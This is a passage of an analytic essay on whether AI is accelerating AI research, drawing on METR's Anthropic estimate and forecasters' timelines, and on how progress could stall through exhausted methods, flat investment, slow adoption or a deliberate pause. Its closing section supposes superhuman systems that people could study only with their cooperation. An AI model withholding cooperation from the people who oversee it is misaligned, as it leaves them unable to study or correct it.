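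Their main evidence is METR's assessment. If AI supplies 80 percent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the AI-driven speed-up is 1.7-fold. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. With Tadepalli's share of less than half, the same calculation gives a speed-up of less than 1.45-fold.

How much such a difference matters depends on the method of extrapolation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described a method they favoured for predicting when AI could take over coding. They take the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers, subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. If AI now makes engineers 3 times as fast, the remainder is 2. If that doubles every four months, it reaches 16 after a year and engineers are 17 times as fast, compared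 with only 6.7 times if it doubles every eight months.

An error in the estimate of today's speed-up matters less. If engineers are really only twice as fast, the remainder is 1 instead of 2, and everything happens one doubling later, which is four months in the first case. Such forecasts therefore depend mainly on how quickly the speed-up is growing. METR's public report covers the size of the current speed-up in much more detail than its growth, and Anthropic redacted details of the forecasts METR saw.

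*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data on who leads its research. In that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is a long way to project from data that began in February and were scored by the company's own models. In May, Todd had judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to explain the jump in ability with Claude Mythos Preview.

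In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He also complains that people are reacting to something the laboratories had been saying for months. The reported speed-up did exceed some careful predictions. For example, Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

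Because so many forecasters changed their minds in response to the same assessment, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the assessment itself. If the 1.9 figure turns out to be too high, most of them will have to revise their forecasts back.

Before this evidence existed, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) found that researchers disagreed widely about when AI could do all of their work. Owen concluded that AI could speed up coding and debugging in particular, which is where it has since helped most.

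*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assistant to autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would happen afterwards. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the laboratories. The laboratory researchers may know more about unpublished progress, but they also work among people who expect explosive growth.

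Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep the most capable systems for research increasingly to themselves. This has begun to happen, at least temporarily. METR's estimate relies on several Anthropic models that the public has never used, and without them the acceleration looks smaller.

### Telling a single speed-up from a strengthening loop

AI could double the pace of research once and then add nothing more, for example by taking over programming while people still do everything else. Or each new model could speed up research more than the last one did. These two cases look much the same at first. The table shows the index points gained from now on in three cases, starting from Anthropic's earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year.

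| | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old pace returns | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| The pace stays at twice the old one | 8 | 16 | 31 |
| The pace rises steadily from twice to four times the old one | 9 | 19 | 47 |

Three months of data would show whether the recent acceleration was only a temporary jump. Telling the other two cases apart would take most of a year, because a difference of one to three points is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate. In the third case, research would by then be running at four times the old pace.

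Faster progress in AI ability would not prove that AI is speeding up AI research either. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI ability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem before they answer, and a new kind of training can speed up progress without any help from AI. Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up, perhaps because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. If AI were improving AI research in general, progress should eventually speed up on tests like WeirdML too.

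Laboratories could look for the cause directly by giving some research teams, chosen at random, the newest internal model and others the previous one, with the same number of people and chips, and comparing what the teams achieve after a few months. If they repeated this with every generation, the newer model's advantage would shrink if the gain were one-time, and should hold steady or grow if the loop were strengthening. This would also avoid the problem with Anthropic's past year, when models, staff and probably experimental computing all increased together.

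The tasks AI takes over next will also help show how much it can speed up research. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. If the ratings for programming reach the top while those for choosing research directions stay low, the speed-up will level off, as in the project that can't take less than 50 days. If the low ratings rise as well, research can speed up further before it levels off.

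The time between models may also shrink. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. A generation might now take a month or two. Equally, the company might have trained several models side by side, in which case none of them helped build the next. METR could settle this by publishing when staff began using each model and when work on the next one started.

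Finally, measurements have to keep up with the models' progress. METR titled its November update on public models *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, so future gains could look smaller than they are. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed that laboratories publish how well their models predict text after the first stage of training. That measure has no pass mark, but it misses everything models learn in later stages.

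Epoch AI's invention test would be harder to saturate, because researchers can replace the target whenever they find a new method. The target has to stay secret until the models have finished, so laboratories would have to hold back some of their own discoveries to use as tests.

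## How progress could slow for years or decades

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as they were a year ago, but AI has advanced quickly before and then stalled. A long slowdown is a period of several years or more in which AI's abilities improve much more slowly than before, or not at all. It could have four causes, each of which would end differently:

- AI has reached a ceiling that no method can raise. The slowdown is then permanent.
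- The current method is exhausted and nobody has found the next one. The slowdown lasts until someone does.
- Money, chips, energy or some other input stops growing. Progress picks up again when the input does.
- People decide to stop or limit AI development. The slowdown lasts as long as the decision holds.

The known physical limits are far above human ability, so a permanent ceiling is the least likely cause of an early slowdown. The other causes can occur together, and one can lead to another.

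### Why an exhausted method looks like a ceiling

Progress with a new method often follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again as the method nears its limit. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems typically takes this shape, and that nobody knows when the automation of AI research will start to level off.

AI's ability can rise steadily even when every method behind it eventually levels off, because several S-curves in a row can add up to nearly a straight line. Suppose each method eventually adds 10 points to AI's ability, with three-quarters of the gain coming within eight years, and each reaches its fastest growth five years after the one before. Together, the methods raise ability by 1.98 to 2.02 points a year.

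If the next method comes twenty years late, growth in ability falls to 0.4 points a year five years after the last method's fastest growth, and to 0.04 five years after that. Progress runs at less than a tenth of its usual speed for about twelve years, and returns to its usual speed once the new method takes hold.

Researchers in those twelve years would find that a curve with a maximum fitted their data almost perfectly. They might conclude that AI had reached its final ceiling, when only their current method had reached its limit. They would learn they were wrong when they found a better method, but by then the slowdown would be ending.

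Gains on a test can shrink even when AI progress has not slowed, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reports that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi takes this as evidence of diminishing returns. But raising a score from 44 to 60 percent removes 29 percent of the errors, and raising it from 88 to 91.6 percent removes 30 percent. The smaller gain in points may therefore be just as large an improvement, though the spending figures still suggest that each improvement cost more.

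One disappointing model is even weaker evidence of a slowdown. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, many people became more interested in the view that AI will change the world slowly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written by proponents of that view, calls this reaction strange because people can infer little about the long-term trend from a single product.

### The AI winters

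AI went through two long slowdowns in the twentieth century, called AI winters. The first began in the mid-1970s. Early programs had solved puzzles and proved simple theorems by searching through combinations of steps, but the number of combinations exploded as the problems grew. The mathematician James Lighthill criticized AI research for this problem in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, and Britain then cut AI research at most of its universities. The US defence research agency also reduced its support.

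Funding for AI returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. They were useful for narrow jobs, such as choosing the parts for a computer order. But people had to write and update every rule by hand, and the programs failed on cases the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and a second AI winter followed.

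In both winters, a method stopped producing progress, and then funding fell. Later methods went much further, so the winters were not caused by a permanent ceiling. Funders made the cuts because they had stopped believing AI would become capable, not because they wanted to keep it from becoming too capable. The cuts probably made the winters longer, because fewer people were left to look for the next method.

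Part of that next method already existed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which is still used to train neural networks, but computers were too slow and datasets too small to show what it could do. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards made for video games, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, a dollar bought about 38,000 times as much computing power in 2012 as in 1986. Computers had kept improving for reasons unrelated to AI, even when funding for AI dried up.

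Vinge's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007) describes an AI winter in which hardware also stops improving. In this "Age of Failed Dreams", nobody works out how to write software that makes good use of more powerful machines, and large automation projects fail so badly that their backers abandon them. Customers then have no reason to buy faster chips, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though chips have not reached a physical limit. Research on chip materials also stagnates, partly because it depended on better computers. In this scenario, the Singularity still has not happened by 2040.

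Vinge then considered three longer futures. In "A Return to MADness", nuclear powers again threaten each other with mutual assured destruction, perhaps under environmental stress. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and living standards rise everywhere. In "The Wheel of Time", which Vinge found much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. A world without superintelligence could therefore still be dangerous. Vinge still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

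The best reply to the Age of Failed Dreams is that programmers didn't have to write the software, because neural networks turn extra computing power into extra ability by learning. Demand for chips has soared as a result. But the second half of Vinge's story could still happen. If several generations of expensive models disappointed their buyers, investors might withdraw and chipmakers might cancel planned factories, as happened on a smaller scale in 1987.

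### Whether the present method could run out

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a singularity by 2045. They argued that a "complexity brake" in science would slow AI down: the more people learn about intelligence, the more complicated it turns out to be, and the harder each further step becomes.

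According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs suitable software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, which they thought unlikely.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied within days that engineers can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, but training turned out to be a better example, since developers have built language models without a theory of the brain and without knowing how most of the finished model works. The complexity brake on neuroscience may be real, but it didn't prevent this progress in AI. The more general claim that AI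 research gets harder as it advances still stands, but this slows progress only if the research effort grows too slowly to make up for it.

In a newer argument, Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI trained mainly on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. It seems very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

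No person could have done this from the same books either, since people needed more than two centuries of new observations and mathematics. The example is therefore better evidence that an isolated system needs outside information than that AI can't form concepts. But if new concepts must come from physical experiments, AI might advance at the pace of laboratory science once it had absorbed what people already know.

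Genewein and colleagues also report that most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. This makes a sudden halt less likely, since many lines of work would have to stop producing gains at the same time. But that could happen if they were all refinements of the same method. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that returns diminish within the present paradigm but notes that AI might help find the next one. Running out of improvements to a method would then cause a long slowdown only if it happened before AI was good enough to help replace that method.

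### Losses in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects progress to slow even if no single resource runs out. In March 2026 he argued in Interconnects that recursive self-improvement rests on three assumptions: that models can keep producing better models, that each brings a larger improvement than the last, and that friction doesn't build up. He thinks friction will undermine all three, and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". He predicted at least a year of rapid progress, but a long-run trend that looks more linear than exponential.

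Progress could slow partly because agents are best at improving a single measure, such as how well a model predicts text, while a useful model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says the best researchers can make many ideas work together. He estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at anything else.

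The loop can keep growing despite friction as long as each gain, after losses, still leads to a larger one, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Lambert's case for a slowdown is strongest if losses rise as laboratories add agents and chips, since the loop could then start above that threshold and later fall below it. In that case, progress would be very fast for a few years and then slow.

The doubling that METR reported at Anthropic fits this pattern as well as it fits an intelligence explosion. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the scale, since a straight line on Epoch AI's index corresponds to exponential growth in METR's time horizon. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing even faster than its models' abilities. If spending is driving the acceleration, progress could slow when spending stops growing.

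### If investment stops growing

Genewein and colleagues break the growth of effective compute into three rough yearly factors. Better hardware multiplies computing power per dollar by 1.5, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these factors give 11.25-fold growth per year, which they round down to tenfold. The table uses 11.25 and removes the sources of growth step by step. "Half as fast" means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as long.

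| | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Time to match ten years at the full pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors continue | 11.25 times | 32 billion times | 10 years |
| Investment stays level | 4.5 times | 3.4 million times | 16 years |
| Investment stays level and algorithms improve half as fast | 2.6 times | 14,000 times | 25 years |
| Investment stays level and algorithms stop improving | 1.5 times | 58 times | 60 years |

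With level investment, effective compute ends the decade about 9,500 times lower than it would at the full pace. The effect on ability may be much milder. If every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability, AI gains 10.5 such steps in ten years at the full pace and 6.5 with level investment. Slower algorithmic progress reduces the 6.5 steps to 4.1, and a complete halt in algorithmic progress reduces them to 1.8. If ability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, level investment also leaves ability about 9,500 times lower.

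Level investment would probably slow algorithms as well, because researchers need chips for their experiments, though automating more of the research could offset this.

Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. If the world spends $500 billion a year on AI hardware, six years of such growth would raise that to about $122 trillion, roughly the present yearly output of the world economy. Unless AI makes the economy itself grow extraordinarily fast, investment growth has to slow within a few years. Genewein and colleagues think when this happens depends on how much money AI earns, which is hard to predict.

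Even if the best models stopped improving, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. On their more cautious figure of a fourfold fall in cost each year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few companies can afford now.

### Slow adoption

Cheap and capable AI may still take decades to change how people work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that the invention of new methods, the development of products and their adoption each have their own speed limit. They reject a fast takeoff but don't claim that progress will stop.

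*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates the delay with factories. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing only the engine with electric power, which didn't work well. The large gains came from rearranging the whole factory around power that could go anywhere, which took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

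Slow adoption would slow the growth of AI's abilities only if models needed experience from widespread use in order to improve. Narayanan argues that they do in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference. He says that AI now has to learn by doing, and points to the decades that self-driving cars have taken. *Lab vs. Life* identifies this claim as the main point of disagreement with forecasts such as "AI 2027", in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation.

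The strongest reply is that AI labs are themselves customers for the models they use in research. Their staff can start using a new model the day it is ready and get feedback from their own experiments. *AI is not normal technology* adds that effects that are gradual at first need not stay gradual. Narayanan partly concedes this, saying the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

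But Narayanan doubts that automating tasks will be enough to break it. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task, and so to remain a bottleneck. That is plausible for the next few models, but it would justify a forecast of decades only if AI stayed bad at such work for decades. The history of electricity provides no evidence about whether it will, because electric motors could never do the work of rearranging factories.

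### A decision to stop

Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion failed to happen, the most likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to continue. Genewein and colleagues write that governments might cap AI progress after a serious accident or near miss, criminal or military misuse, or a backlash against lost jobs. The profits from AI and the fear of falling behind a rival work against a cap. If one country acts alone, developers may also move elsewhere.

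The length of the delay depends on how many countries and companies take part, and its after-effects depend on what they stop. If they ban larger training runs for five years while chips and algorithms keep improving at their previous rates, the same budget will buy about 1,800 times as much effective compute at the end of the ban as at the start. If they also halt research on algorithms, it will buy only 7.6 times as much.

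### A slowdown before a fast takeoff

A fast takeoff can still follow a slowdown. Suppose today's method levels off just short of an AI that can do research by itself, and the missing piece takes fifteen years to find. If computing power per dollar grows 1.5 times a year in the meantime, the same money will buy about 440 times as much computing power by the end. A laboratory could then start with 440 times as many AI researchers as it could have afforded without the delay, which could make the takeoff faster.

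How much unused computing power builds up during a slowdown depends on the cause. In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, chips stop improving as well, so no reserve builds up. A shortage of energy or factories would also leave less computing power unused.

Limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once could also delay progress. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds such a limit to the usual growth model. In that model, whether progress explodes depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the limit. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers might gain little from most of them for years, then much more as they became better at dividing up the work.

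### Before and after AI surpasses people

If progress slows while AI is still well below human level at research, people remain in charge of the next step in AI development. They can study the systems they have, and they still do the work that AI can't. The main danger is that they mistake the limits of one method for a permanent limit on AI and stop preparing for the next method.

Genewein and colleagues point out that if individual AI systems plateaued at about human level, computing power could keep growing. They cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year, which would turn a thousand into more than 15 million in three years. If large groups of human-level systems can outperform any human organisation, AI could far surpass people without any single system becoming more intelligent.

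If progress stops only after AI has far surpassed people, the slowdown won't put people back in the lead. The systems would still be better at science, strategy and persuasion, and they would probably still be getting cheaper to run. People could at least spend years learning how the systems behave while their abilities stayed the same, but they would need the systems' cooperation to study them. If progress had stopped earlier, people could still have refused to build systems this capable.
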